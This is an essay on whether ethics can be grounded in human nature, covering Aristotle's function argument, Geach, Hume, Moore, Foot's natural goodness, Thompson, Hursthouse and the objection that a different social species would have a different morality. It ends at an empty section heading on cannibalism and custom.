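# Grounding ethics in human nature, and the objection that morality would differ for a different social species

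## The idea that human nature settles what is good for humans

Philosophers in one long tradition of ethics hold that we can learn how humans ought to live from facts about what humans are. They start from the premise that humans, like other living things, do well or badly by the standards of their kind. On this view, honesty, courage and justice are part of living well as a human, much as deep roots are part of living well as an oak. The tradition begins with Aristotle in the fourth century BC, continues through the Stoics and Thomas Aquinas, and has revived in English-speaking philosophy since the 1950s.

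Some critics doubt that human nature is rich enough to settle moral questions, and others doubt that facts about nature could ever settle them. An old objection, called the social-nature objection, concerns other species. If humans ought to act justly because of the kind of social animal they are, then an intelligent species with a different social life would apparently have a different morality, however abhorrent to us. Judging this objection requires understanding the reasoning it challenges, much of which goes back to a page or two of Aristotle.

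### The function argument

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle looks for the highest good that people can achieve by acting, one they want for its own sake and for the sake of which they want everything else. Nearly everyone calls this good *eudaimonia*. The word is translated as "happiness" or "flourishing", and it means living well rather than feeling cheerful. Aristotle admits that this agreement amounts to little, because some people identify *eudaimonia* with pleasure and others with honour or money. To get further, he asks what the function of a human being is, using the word *ergon*, which also means "work" or "task".

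Aristotle begins with the principle that anything with a function does well by performing that function well. This is true of flute players and sculptors, and it should be true of human beings if they have a function. He offers two comparisons to suggest that they do. Carpenters and tanners have functions, so it would be odd if a human as such had none. Eyes, hands and feet also have functions, so one might expect the whole person to have one beyond those of the parts.

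Aristotle looks for the human function by setting aside the capacities that humans share with other living things. He rules out nutrition and growth because plants have them, and perception because horses and oxen have it. This leaves an active life of the part of the soul that has reason, which for him includes both thinking and the capacity to obey thought, as when a person's anger gives way to reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* explains that he treats the soul as a connected series of capacities, for growth, movement, perception and so on. The word does not mean a ghost in the body here.

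Aristotle's last step is from having a function to performing it well. A lyre player and a good lyre player both have the function of playing the lyre, but the good one plays it well. Doing something well means doing it with the excellence that belongs to it, and the Greek word *aretē* means both excellence and virtue. So if the human function is rational activity, the good human performs that activity with virtue, and the human good is "activity of soul in accordance with virtue". If there are several virtues, Aristotle adds, it is activity in accordance with the best and most complete of them. It must also fill a complete life, since a short period of such activity is not enough.

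Aristotle's function argument draws a large conclusion from a comparison with flute players and tanners. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends the argument but concedes in *Aristotle's Function Argument* (2008) that critics have attacked it "at almost every point". The steps that matter most for what follows are the claims that humans have a function and that performing it well is good for the one who performs it.

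### Do humans have a function?

A carpenter has a function because people want houses and tables, and an eye has one because the animal needs to see. But nobody gave human beings a job, and they are not organs of a larger animal, so these comparisons suggest that humans have a function but don't come close to proving it.

Korsgaard replies that "function" in Aristotle means how a thing does what it does, not its purpose. Her handout *The Human Good* illustrates the difference with a radio. A radio's purposes include broadcasting music and reporting the news, while its function is, roughly, to transmit electromagnetic waves and make them audible. An organism need have no purpose in that sense, but it constantly wears out and rebuilds itself by feeding, so one can describe its function as maintaining its own form. Humans do what they do by making rational choices. This reading makes the step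 far easier to accept but also less substantial, since few people ever doubted that humans act by choosing, and one may wonder how much about justice could follow from that.

Samuel Baker (2015), in *The Concept of Ergon*, points out that for both Plato and Aristotle the *ergon* of a housebuilder is a house, though nearly all scholars have taken a thing's *ergon* to be its proper activity. The *ergon* of an eye is seeing, because seeing leaves no product behind. Baker therefore takes the argument to be about achievement. The best achievement of a sculptor is an excellent sculpture, and the best achievement of a human is an excellent version of the human *ergon*, which is a certain activity of living. Plato had already given an argument of this type in the first book of the *Republic*, where a thing's *ergon* is what one can do only with it, or best with it. On Baker's reading, Aristotle means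 something more ambitious, namely the end for the sake of which the thing exists as the thing it is. This reading makes better sense of the examples, on which the argument depends, but a reader who doubts that humans exist for the sake of anything will find it harder to accept than Korsgaard's version.

An activity can be *peculiar* to humans without being central to the human good. Only humans cook their food and keep accounts, but no one thinks the human good consists in doing these things well. Appealing to what is peculiar to humans also makes ethics depend on facts about other species. If explorers found a second reasoning species, reason would no longer be peculiar to humans, but its place in human life would not change. A defender does better to drop the appeal to uniqueness and say that reason shapes how humans do everything else, including the eating and perceiving that they share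 with other animals.

### A good human, and what is good for a human

Philosophers have debated whether performing well as a human being benefits the person who does it. *aristotle and immoralism* (2005), a blog post, traces the standard objection to a 1957 article by P. Glassen. The objection is that Aristotle set out to learn what is good *for* a human being, but his function argument seems to tell him what a *good human being* is, and these look like different questions. The post's author is puzzled that the objection greatly troubles some scholars and doesn't bother others at all.

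Being a good member of a species may not be good for the individual. In *The Function Argument in the Eudemian Ethics*, Lee describes a species of spider in which the female eats the male after mating. A male that courts and mates successfully may be an excellent specimen of his kind, but he might have done better for himself by staying away, especially if the female had other food. A person killed for refusing to betray a friend seems to be in much the same position.

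Korsgaard holds that happiness consists in rational activity, rather than being a result that such activity may or may not bring about, because a rational action expresses the agent's own conception of what is worth doing for the sake of what. The spider has no such conception, so the comparison with it is at least unfair. But a capable tyrant has one and acts on it. Korsgaard's reply therefore helps to connect a human's good to reason, but connecting it to justice would take much more argument.

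Lee thinks Aristotle avoids the problem in his other ethical treatise, the *Eudemian Ethics*. There he repeatedly divides the goods that humans can achieve, keeping the better part each time. Goods within the soul are better than goods outside it, activities are better than states and capacities, and complete virtue and a complete life are better than incomplete ones. He reaches almost the same definition of happiness without mentioning the human function, so he cannot wrongly infer what is "good for a human" from what makes a "good human". But this argument relies less on human nature than on general principles about which goods are better, so it won't fully satisfy anyone who wants to derive ethics from the kind of animal humans are.

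In the book manuscript *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, Korsgaard (2025) has since reversed the relation between the two ideas. She separates three ways of calling something good: good of its kind, good for someone, and just plain good. She argues that being good for someone underlies the other two. A good hammer is heavy enough to drive the nail and light enough for the person to control. It would be useless to a fish, so its goodness is from the start goodness for a creature with arms and hands. Good teachers are likewise good for their students. But hammers and teachers are good for somebody else, and if one extends this pattern to "good human", a just person may be good chiefly for the neighbours. That would explain why people praise justice, but it would do little to answer Glassen's question about what justice does for the person who has it.

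Even if both steps succeed, the argument may be too general to recommend any particular virtue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes. If living well means exercising some excellences, it does not yet follow that these are temperance, courage and justice as people ordinarily understand them. Aristotle calls his definition an outline, leaves the details for later, and expects his audience to have had a good upbringing already. Some of the missing detail comes from his view of humans as social animals.

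### More political than bees

In the function chapter, Aristotle remarks that a self-sufficient life is not a solitary one but includes parents, children, wife, friends and fellow citizens, "since man is born for citizenship". He says more in the second chapter of the *Politics*, where he calls humans political animals by nature, more so than bees or any other animals that live in groups. He argues that someone who by nature has no state must be either a bad man or something above humanity, and compares such a person to a lone piece on a draughts board.

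Aristotle's evidence is speech. Other animals use their voices to signal pleasure and pain to one another, but humans can also set out what is useful and harmful, and therefore what is just and unjust. Bees still count as political, since Aristotle says that humans are more political than bees. But the reason he gives is a difference in kind, because bees share work without being able to argue about whether each has done a fair share.

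So justice enters the account as part of how humans in particular live. This gives the outline some of the content it lacked, but it also exposes the account to an objection. Reasoning and living in cities are two different facts about humans, and the function argument doesn't show that they must go together. We can imagine creatures that think and talk as well as we do but live together in a hive, as Charles Darwin later did when he supposed bees with a conscience.

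### Good what?

By the middle of the twentieth century, many philosophers thought that any attempt to derive ethics from nature had misunderstood the word "good". Modern Aristotelians often begin their reply with *Good and Evil* (1956), a short article in which the British philosopher Peter Geach distinguishes two ways an adjective can combine with a noun. Suppose I can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Between us we know that it is a red car. We could not find out that it is a *good* car by separately learning that it is good and that it is a car, because the standard for "good" depends on the noun, while the meaning of "red" does not. Geach calls adjectives like "good" attributive, and he concludes that nothing is simply good or bad, only a good or bad so-and-so.

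Geach argues that "good" can keep one meaning even though what it takes to be good changes from kind to kind, and the features of a good knife are nothing like those of a good stomach. He compares "good" to "square of". There is no single number by which one can multiply any number to get its square, yet "square of" is not ambiguous, and every number has a definite square. Nieswandt (2018), in *Peter Geach's Ethics*, notes that Geach uses this point about grammar to reject both the theory that goodness is a special non-natural property and the theory that to call a thing good is chiefly to express an attitude to it.

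The grammar may not hold everywhere. It seems possible to think a nuclear missile is a bad thing while admitting that it is a superb missile, and this use of "bad" does not obviously take its standard from any noun. Korsgaard also accepts a use of "just plain good", which she thinks people make when they judge an end worth pursuing. Geach concedes that there is "much more difficulty" in getting from "man" to "good man" than from "car" to "good car". He thought the difficulty could be overcome but did not overcome it in the article. Philippa Foot's later account of natural goodness is the best-known attempt to do so.

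### Hume's gap and Moore's open question

David Hume had raised the most famous difficulty two centuries earlier. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he observes that writers on morals spend some time stating what *is* the case and then, without notice, start stating what *ought* to be. He says that an "ought" expresses a new relation, and that these writers should explain how it follows from claims so unlike it. On this objection, even if humans are rational, social animals, a further reason is needed to show that anyone should do anything about it.

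The Aristotelian replies that the argument starts from facts that are already partly evaluative, rather than from a bare "is". Someone who knows what a knife or an eye is already knows something about what would make it good or defective, and the same goes for living things. If this works, it bridges the gap between fact and evaluation, but not yet the gap between evaluation and action. Geach imagines a man who intends to commit adultery, accepts that adultery is a bad human act, and asks why that should stop him. Geach thinks the question is fair, and that the only relevant answer appeals to something the man wants. Many people do not want to play good tennis, so they can ignore advice about their backhand. But nobody can avoid choosing how to act, so calling a way of acting good or bad bears on a choice that everyone is making.

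I am not sure the adulterer has to concede. He is choosing an act, and presumably he wants it to be good in some respect. But Glassen's problem arises again here, because he may not have to want it to be good *as a human act*, rather than good for his own purposes.

Hume also argues that nothing is "more unphilosophical" than equating virtue with what is natural, because none of the meanings he considers for "natural" separates virtue from vice. If it means "not miraculous", vice is as natural as virtue. If it means "usual", heroic virtue is as unnatural as brutal barbarity. If it means "not artificial", neither is natural, since people perform both virtuous and vicious actions by design. The Aristotelian can accept all of this, because Aristotle uses "nature" in a different sense, to mean what belongs to the life of a thing as a member of its kind. But the Aristotelian must then explain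 how anyone discovers what belongs to a kind's life without just counting what its members usually do.

G. E. Moore's challenge is about the meaning of "good". In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he considers definitions such as "pleasant" or "what we desire to desire" and argues that, whatever the definition, one can still sensibly ask whether the thing so defined is good. Wondering whether pleasure is good is different from wondering whether pleasure is pleasant, so "good" and "pleasant" stand for different notions. Since the test gives the same result each time, Moore concludes that "good" is simple and indefinable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, some philosophers still build on this argument and others dismiss it as crudely fallacious. One reason for dismissing it is that a question can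 stay open for a speaker even when the matter itself is settled, just as people who knew what they meant by "water" could wonder whether it was H₂O.

Geach gives a different answer, based on the grammar of "good". "Is it good?" has no definite meaning until someone supplies the noun, so the fact that the question always seems open proves little. It seems less open when we ask whether a knife that is sharp, well balanced and easy to hold is a good knife. I think this is right about knives, but the question stays more open for humans. A reader can grant that someone reasons well, keeps promises and gets on with the neighbours, and still wonder whether that makes them a good human being, or whether being one is worth the effort.

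### Three families of theory, and two questions

Three kinds of theory connect ethics with human nature. Aristotelian naturalism holds that being a good human, including being morally good, consists in living well as a member of the human kind. Natural law theorists, who look mainly to Aquinas, hold that reason recognises certain goods to which human nature inclines, such as life, offspring and knowledge of the truth, and derives from them precepts with the force of law. For Aquinas, that law ultimately comes from God. Evolutionary ethics is the attempt to explain or justify morality by the evolutionary history of human social instincts. Moore's question challenges the attempt to justify morality this way, because one can know that a trait is "more evolved" (an example from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on Moore) and still ask whether it is good.

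All of them face the question of what follows for a species with another nature. Hume asks why incest is a crime in humans when the same act in animals has no moral turpitude. He meant this as a problem for philosophers who found morality in abstract relations that reason discerns, since the relations are the same in both cases. An Aristotelian can answer that the standard for judging a creature depends on its kind, and that humans and other animals are different kinds. But this makes the standard relative to species, which raises the question of how far the relativity goes. If some animal could reason about what it does, as dogs cannot, and its way of life included killing its siblings or eating its dead, would it be right to do so?

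The other question is whether existing is itself good. An account of what makes a good knife does not settle whether there ought to be any knives. Likewise, an account of living well as a human may leave open whether it is good that a given human goes on living, or that there are humans at all. Geach would ask what noun "good" goes with here. He thinks it makes no sense to ask whether even Caesar's murder was a good or bad *event*, though we can ask whether it was a bad thing to happen to a living organism, or a good or bad act by the murderers. Korsgaard holds that value came into the world with life and that whatever is good is good for someone. Neither view makes it obvious for whom, or as what, the continued existence of the human species would be good.

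## A wolf that eats but does not hunt, and Philippa Foot's account of goodness

Geach did not explain how to get from "man" to "good man". The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1920–2010) tried to do so in *Natural Goodness* (2001), which starts from plants and animals. Wolves hunt in packs, and Foot imagines a wolf that eats its share of the kill but takes no part in the hunt. She also imagines a honeybee that finds nectar but does not perform the dance that leads other bees to it. In her view there is something wrong with both animals, just as there would be if they were lame or half blind. She argues that there is something wrong with an unjust human in the same sense.

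Foot wanted to show that moral judgements can be objectively true. She told the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, in *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009), that the news of the Nazi concentration camps drew her to moral philosophy in 1945. The leading theories at the time treated a moral judgement as the expression of an attitude, so anyone who told a Nazi that he was wrong would only be expressing an opposing attitude. Foot thought this had to be a mistake, but she did not find an alternative that satisfied her until the 1980s.

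### What "bobcats have four legs" means

If the wolf is defective, it falls short of some standard, and Foot needs to explain where that standard comes from. Her explanation builds on the work of her former graduate student Michael Thompson, who noticed that the sentences in field guides have an odd logic. "Bobcats have four legs" is true even though some bobcats have lost a leg, and, as Moosavi points out in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, it would still be true if most of them had lost one in accidents. So the sentence doesn't mean that all bobcats, or even most, have four legs.

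Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, makes the same point with an imaginary jellyfish, the umbrella jelly. A naturalist writes that the adult lays hundreds of eggs, and that the egg turns into a polyp and then into an adult. The population stays roughly the same size over the generations, so almost every egg must die early. The naturalist's description is still a correct account of how umbrella jellies live.

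Thompson calls such statements Aristotelian categoricals. Andreou (2006) sets out a rule of inference for them in *Getting On in a Varied World*: from "the S is F" and "the S is G", it follows that the S is both F and G. Someone who reads in a field guide that bobcats have four legs and that they breed in spring can therefore infer that the bobcat is a four-legged animal that breeds in spring. The rule does not hold for statements about majorities. If 60 per cent of the bobcats in a valley are female and 60 per cent are under three years old, as few as 20 per cent may be young females.

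Applying the rule repeatedly will probably produce a description that fits no actual animal. Suppose a full account of the bobcat lists a thousand features, and 99 per cent of bobcats have each one, independently of the rest. Only about one bobcat in 23,000 would have them all. With two thousand features, it would be about one in 500 million. Thompson comments that "nobody's perfect". A categorical describes how a kind of creature lives, and a survey of its members is only part of the evidence for it.

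Thompson argues that a naturalist needs some idea of an animal's life form even to describe it, so she does not describe the animal first and then bring in a standard from outside. Calling something a tentacle, rather than a parasite or a tumour, already assumes something about how creatures of this kind are put together. In his example, a naturalist finds her first umbrella jelly and takes it for a cross jelly, a species she knows. She concludes that it is badly deformed, with stunted tentacles and too many mouths. Then she finds reefs full of these jellies. The first one was healthy, and she had misjudged it because she was wrong about what kind of animal it was.

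This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that "defective" merely expresses a human preference, because people can see that the naturalist corrected an error whether or not they like jellyfish. But so far the reply applies only to jellyfish, and it does not show that any creature has a reason to care about such standards.

### From a description to a defect

Thompson moves from description to evaluation in one step. If the bobcat has four legs and this bobcat has three, then this bobcat is defective in that respect. Foot accepts the step but restricts it, because otherwise every departure from a field guide would count as a defect. A male peacock with a dull tail has a natural defect because he will have trouble attracting a mate. A blue tit that lacks its species' blue patch on the head is merely unusual, because as far as Foot knows, the patch does nothing for the bird.

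Foot therefore asks what part a feature plays in the life of the species, not how common it is. Every living thing has to develop, maintain itself and reproduce, and she asks how a particular species does so. Wolves live on meat, which they get by hunting together. A wolf must therefore join the hunt to live as wolves do, and one that doesn't is defective. Foot means the part a feature plays now, which need not be what natural selection favoured it for, although some critics object that biologists have no use for a notion of function separate from evolution.

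The standard also depends on the setting. A lion in a zoo might be easier to keep, and better off, without fierceness, but Foot would still call the lack a defect because lions don't naturally live in zoos. Foxes that have moved into cities are a harder case because they can find food without running fast. Foot concedes to Voorhoeve that their needs may now differ from those of other foxes, but she doesn't think it matters exactly where the line falls. That seems fair for foxes, but humans have remade their surroundings so often that it is hard to say what their natural habitat is. Foot accepts that some standards for humans will change with their way of life, but insists that others will not, because people everywhere need courage, temperance and wisdom.

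### Why humans need promises

Foot extends her account from wolves to humans using an idea from her friend and colleague Elizabeth Anscombe, who drew attention to a kind of necessity that Foot calls Aristotelian. Something is necessary in this sense if a good depends on it. Plants need water and birds need to build nests because they cannot attain what is good for them otherwise. In *On Promising and Its Justice* (1969), Anscombe argues that humans need promises in the same way.

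The argument begins with the fact that people constantly need others to do things for them, often later and when they are not there to make sure it happens. Force and affection can secure some of this help, but not enough. A farmer who helps with a neighbour's harvest in July may need help with his own in September, and he can't rely on the neighbour being fond of him. A promise gives the neighbour a reason to turn up that does not depend on how he feels in September. It can do this only if people generally treat "I promised" as a reason even when they would rather do something else. So humans need the practice of promising, which depends on people keeping their word.

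Foot's own example is harder, because breaking the promise would apparently hurt nobody. *John Hare's God's Command, 4.4.3, "The Good Promise-Keeper"*, on Moral Apologetics, recounts how an anthropologist promised a Malayan man never to photograph him, then later had the chance to take a valuable picture without being caught. Foot holds that he would have acted badly if he had taken it. People invented promising to help them live together. The obligation a promise creates is not absolute, but it doesn't lapse whenever breaking the promise is harmless. Her point is about what kind of reason a promise gives, so she doesn't have to show that this photograph would have weakened anyone's trust.

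She told Voorhoeve that she would argue for rights in a similar way. Society depends on a strict rule against killing people and taking their tools, so people have a right not to be treated in these ways. They have no right not to be annoyed, because that isn't important enough in human life.

It is uncertain how much of morality this pattern can explain. Vogler (2020), in *Aristotelian Necessity*, describes it as a way to account for "a great deal of ethics", which is a weaker claim than that it accounts for all of ethics. In an essay discussed in Settegast's (2019) review of *Philippa Foot on Goodness and Virtue*, Anselm Müller considers a sceptic who doubts that the pattern covers the absolute prohibition on murder. Anscombe herself had written of a "mystical" value that goes beyond usefulness, and the wrong done to a murdered person does seem to be more than damage to an arrangement that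 people need.

### A defect of the will

Foot thinks that an unjust person has a defect of the will, much as a short-sighted person has a defect of the eyes. Andreou explains that short sight is a defect in humans because of the function of sight in human life, and injustice is a defect because of the function of cooperation. Foot uses "the will" to mean people's capacity to recognise reasons and act on them, not an inner push towards action, so having a good will means being good at practical reason.

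Humans differ most from wolves in how they pursue what is good. Animals go for the good thing they see, Foot writes, whereas humans "go for what they see as good". An animal that liked alcohol and had plenty of it would probably drink itself to death. A human can understand what the drink is doing and stop, so humans can have the virtue of temperance and need it. Foot asks Voorhoeve why anyone should think humans need temperance in a quite different sense from the way deer need to be swift. One difference is that we don't blame a deer for being slow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains that on her view we can blame people for defects of the will because these, unlike most natural defects, are attributable to the people who have them.

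If practical reason is like sight, its standards should vary from species to species as those of sight do. An owl needs to see well at night, but a human who can't see as well as an owl at night has nothing wrong with his eyes. Foot and Thompson conclude that standards of practical reason are also relative to species. For Foot, what counts as a good reason for a human depends on what humans need. Kant, by contrast, thought that the same moral law binds every rational being, and followers of Hume think that reason in any creature serves whatever desires that creature has.

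Thompson sees that this leaves the theory open to the social-nature objection, and he accepts the consequence. In Plato's dialogues, Callicles and Thrasymachus argue that justice is a mere convention and that a strong person does better without it. Thompson believes they were wrong about humans but says they might be exactly right about Martians. He adds that Callicles could accept the whole framework of life forms and natural defects and say that the just human is the stunted one, like a bonsai tree. So the framework alone does not support justice, and Foot has to defend a particular view of how humans live.

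Foot begins with deprivation, since people agree more easily about what humans suffer from lacking than about the ideal life. Humans need to be able to learn a language, and they need enough imagination to follow stories, join in songs and laugh at jokes. Someone without these abilities might survive and have children, but would still be deprived. The blog post *Notes on "Natural Goodness"* (2014) objects that its author doesn't dance and doesn't feel deprived. But Foot is talking about abilities rather than activities, and most people who never dance would still be sorry to lose the ability to enjoy music or understand a joke. The objection is more useful as a warning that the longer Foot's list of needs becomes, the more it risks describing the life of some people rather than the life of humans in general.

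### Hursthouse's four ends

Rosalind Hursthouse, a New Zealand philosopher inspired by Foot's work, gives a more explicit scheme in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). She starts with plants. We evaluate a plant's parts, such as its roots, and its operations, such as growing and taking in water, by how well they serve its survival and the continuance of its species. With more complex animals, we also evaluate what they do, feel and want. Because these animals can suffer and enjoy themselves, they have a third end, the freedom from pain and the enjoyment characteristic of their kind. Social animals have a fourth, the good functioning of the group, which for Hursthouse means that the group enables its members to live well in the way characteristic of their species.

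So a social animal has four aspects to evaluate (parts, operations, actions, and emotions and desires) and four ends for them to serve (survival, continuance of the species, enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good of the group). These ends can conflict. A worker bee that stings a bear to defend the hive usually dies, but it is not defective, because defending the hive this way is part of how worker bees live.

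Ethical evaluation of humans mostly concerns actions, emotions and desires, and Hursthouse has to account for how reason affects these. Biology largely fixes how wolves feed and raise their young, but humans do these things in countless ways and can change a way they come to think is bad. She concludes that humans characteristically live in a *rational* way, by which she means any way that we can rightly see as good and as something we have reason to do. This condition applies to the ends themselves, so although people can enjoy cruelty, for instance, it does not count as a characteristic human enjoyment unless they can rightly see it as good.

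Honesty illustrates how the scheme works. It involves both actions, such as telling the truth and not cheating, and feelings, such as disliking deceit and being ashamed of one's own. It generally helps people survive, because they depend on one another for warnings and give little weight to a known liar's, although telling the truth can also get a person killed. It helps the species continue, because human children have to learn much from adults that they could not find out for themselves. Hursthouse stresses that without honesty people could not build up knowledge and pass it on. They would also miss the enjoyment of loving relationships, which depend on trust, and would find it hard to cooperate. People can also rightly see honesty as good when they think about it, as honest people already do when they treat "it wouldn't be fair to deceive her" as a sufficient reason.

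So the scheme supports honesty as a general trait, but it doesn't settle whether one may lie to a kidnapper. Foot, who did not think moral reasons always win, allowed that a soldier in enemy hands may lie to save himself. A more serious problem is that someone who was truthful with family and friends but cheated strangers whenever it was safe would seem to serve most of the four ends quite well. Hursthouse can reply that nobody could rightly see this as a good way to live, but that reply depends heavily on the word "rightly", and readers disagree about whether she is entitled to it. Settegast reports that the philosopher Jennifer Frey takes Hursthouse to be offering an empirical theory of human nature, in which case Hursthouse would need some independent way to establish what is right. He reads her instead as describing a structure that the four ends already give to people's ethical thinking.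 That reading makes the scheme less circular than it looks, but also less likely to persuade someone who doesn't already think that way.

### What the pack needs and what the wolf needs

Andreou raises the most obvious objection to Foot. Perhaps humans as a group cannot get on without justice, but an individual human can, and living without it might serve her purposes quite well. A cheat depends on other people's honesty, which is usually plentiful.

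The wolf has the same opportunity. *Notes on "Natural Goodness"* suggests that a wolf that never hunted might eventually lose its share of the meat, but that one that held back now and then would get the food with less effort. Real wolves apparently do something like this. *Nonlinear effects of group size on the success of wolves hunting elk*, a field study, followed individually known wolves in Yellowstone National Park. Hunting success levelled off in groups of more than four, which the study attributes to wolves withholding effort. As groups grew, effort dropped faster in the dangerous tasks of grabbing and restraining the elk, and among wolves that had no dependent young.

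Foot could reply that free riding may be common and still be a defect, just as missing teeth are common in humans. But these wolves seem to hold back when others can manage without them, and especially when they might get hurt. A naturalist could reasonably include "in a large pack, the wolf holds back" among the truths about how wolves live, since holding back clearly helps keep a wolf alive. In that case some free-riding wolves would be behaving as wolves should. This suggests that Foot judged the wolf too quickly, and that whether a free rider is defective may depend on how much it takes and when. It doesn't refute her theory, since a wolf that never hunted might still be defective.

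The first part of Foot's answer is that a defect need not harm the creature that has it. A bee that doesn't dance may suffer nothing, but Foot still counts it as defective, because bees of its kind live by telling one another where the nectar is. In a footnote she adds that what a member of a species is or does may benefit others rather than itself. Levy (2009) gives another example of the general character of these judgements, in which a slow deer escapes a trap because a faster one got there first. Being slow was lucky for that deer, but slowness is still a defect in deer.

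So injustice can be a defect even though it sometimes pays. In support of this, Hursthouse argues that if a good human were one who took whatever he wanted, a community of good humans would not give their children moral training or even look after them, and the children would die of neglect. It follows that this character can't be the standard for every human. We could conclude that justice is the standard for every human only if all sound members of a species had to have the same character, which Andreou denies.

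The cheat can also admit that he is a defective human and ask why he should mind. Foot had struggled with this question for more than forty years and changed her mind about it twice. In 1959 she argued that justice benefits the just person, because anyone who lives among others needs the virtues as much as they need the use of their limbs. The difficulty was what she called the tight corner, where a person may lose everything by acting justly. By 1972 she had concluded that morality, like etiquette, gives people reasons only if they care about it. She wrote that someone who rejects morality can be guilty of "villainy but not of inconsistency".

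Her final answer came from her friend Warren Quinn's question of why anyone should think it matters to be rational if reason could recommend despicable acts. Philosophers had usually started with a theory of rationality, such as getting as much as possible of what one wants, and then tried to show that justice is rational by that standard. Foot came to think that a theory of rationality should instead have to fit what we know about acting well. She discusses a farm boy from the Sudetenland who accepted execution rather than join the SS. If a theory implies that his choice was irrational, she says, that counts against the theory.

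Foot has a more careful argument for those who do not share this confidence. She describes to Voorhoeve a young smoker who says he doesn't care about getting lung cancer in twenty years' time. Voorhoeve is conflicted about whether this is irrational. Foot observes that most of us would call the smoker silly, even though he is doing exactly what he wants. So we already accept that people can have reasons that do not depend on what they now care about. She then challenges her critics to find a basis for including prudence in rationality but not justice and charity.

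A fairly natural difference between smoking and injustice is that the smoker will be the one who gets cancer, whereas the victims of injustice are other people. Foot can answer that this only restates the difference between prudence and justice, and doesn't show that reason must follow that difference. That is correct, but her critic can say the same about her grouping the two together. She groups them as things that humans need, and the dispute is about whether what humans need gives a reason to *each* human. Deligiorgi (2019), in *Moral Natural Norms*, makes the related complaint that a natural history of how humans achieve their good is not a ground for acting. She takes it from John McDowell, who imagines a wolf that acquires reason and asks why it should do its share. Müller's sceptic similarly objects that Foot may give people evidence that humans ought to be just without giving them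 a commitment to justice.

Foot also tries to show that the wicked do not really do well. She asks Voorhoeve to consider Frederick and Rosemary West, who abused and murdered children and enjoyed it. Foot thinks it would be absurd to say that someone who enabled them to continue had *benefited* them. If so, pleasure in doing evil cannot be part of what is good for a human, and happiness, when it means the human good, is the enjoyment of good things.

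The example is powerful, but it may not prove much about ordinary injustice. A businessman who cheats his partner and spends the money on his children's education seems to enjoy good things, and somebody who helped him would seem to have done him a favour. Settegast describes a dilemma that Gavin Lawrence raises for Foot, who holds that virtue is necessary but not sufficient for happiness. If we can say what happiness is without mentioning virtue, it is unclear why virtue is necessary for it, and if we can't, it is unclear why virtue isn't sufficient. Settegast suggests that virtue is one of several things a good human life needs, which would explain how it could be necessary without being sufficient. But the businessman would presumably deny that a good life needs virtue.

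### An instance or an analogy?

Foot had planned to call her book *The Grammar of Goodness*. In *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, Lott (2018) says that by "grammar" Foot meant the logical connections among a class of judgements. When Voorhoeve asked her whether moral goodness is a subclass of natural goodness, she replied "Exactly". Moosavi defends this reading. On this reading, justice in a human is good in the same way as deep roots are in an oak, so moral truths are natural truths and need no special realm. If it is right, the case against the unjust human has the same form as the case against the wolf. If moral and natural goodness are only analogous, the wolf is a helpful illustration, but the argument about humans needs independent support.

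Some of what Foot wrote points towards an analogy. Hacker-Wright (2020), in *Virtues as Perfections of Human Powers*, complains that many readers ignore her statement that the human good is *sui generis*, or of its own kind. Foot says that being unable to have children is a defect in a human, but that choosing not to have them need not be, since a person may have other work to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that critics misread her if they take her to recommend whatever helps humans survive and reproduce. This protects her from some ugly conclusions, but it also means that the facts about survival and reproduction that made the wolf seem so easy to judge cannot settle how to judge a human.

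The two judgements may also rest on different kinds of knowledge. A botanist learns about oaks by observing them. Thompson argues that people know some things about the human life form without observing other humans, because each person can think of it as "the life form I bear", just as each can think "I" without first identifying somebody by observation. He needs something like this to keep ethics from becoming a branch of biology. But Callicles is human too, and presumably thinks he knows the human life form in this way.

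Matthias Haase, in another of the essays that Settegast reviews, tries to explain how human goodness could be of its own kind and still be natural goodness. He argues that reason transforms the whole of human life rather than being added on top of an animal life, so that even feeding and reproducing become different activities in a creature that understands what it is doing. Haase also suggests that conflict between the wills of those who share this transformed kind of life cannot be inevitable, and that relations of justice might therefore hold even between members of different rational species. Thompson's Martians would then have less room to be immoralists than Thompson supposes. Settegast finds the idea intriguing but worries that it bases justice on rational life as such, as Kant did, rather than on the life of a particular species.

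## People who eat human flesh, in Aristotle, the Stoics and Aquinas

Long before Thompson wrote about Martians, philosophers tested appeals to nature against reports of people who ate human flesh. Since these people were human, nobody could explain their conduct by attributing it to a different nature. Either human nature leaves open what to do with the dead, or some peoples live against their nature, and anyone who claims the second has to explain how they know.

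### Two ways to treat a dead father

Herodotus tells the best-known story in the third book of his *Histories* (3.38), from the fifth century BC. It follows his account of the Persian king Cambyses, who mocked other people's religion and burned their sacred images. Herodotus thinks Cambyses must have been mad to laugh at such things, because every nation would pick its own customs as the best if it could choose from all those in the world.

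Herodotus tells a story about Darius, king of Persia, as evidence of the power of custom. Darius asked some Greeks how much he would have to pay them to eat their fathers' dead bodies, and they answered that no sum would tempt them. He then summoned some Indians, the Callatiae, who did eat their dead fathers, and asked what they would take to burn the bodies instead. The Greeks listened through an interpreter as the Callatiae cried out and begged him not to speak of such a thing. Herodotus concludes that the poet Pindar was right to call custom the king of all.

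If this happened, it shows that people can be horrified by what others regard as a duty, and that the strength of their horror is a poor guide to who is right, since both sides were fully horrified. That is a good reply to anyone who takes his own disgust as a perception of what is natural. But one practice may still be better than the other, because two peoples can be equally certain and one of them mistaken. Herodotus himself doesn't conclude that the practices are equally good, and he condemns Cambyses without excusing him by appeal to the customs of kings.

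The Greeks and the Callatiae also seem to agree that a son owes his dead father proper treatment, and each is appalled at the thought of failing him. Herodotus doesn't explain why the Callatiae ate their fathers, but their horror makes this a reasonable inference. An Aristotelian could build on it in the way Anscombe built on promises. Perhaps humans need some way of honouring their dead, and custom settles which. If so, the Callatiae's practice isn't a counterexample to a natural standard, just as bowing isn't a counterexample to a standard of politeness.

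### An argument from disagreement

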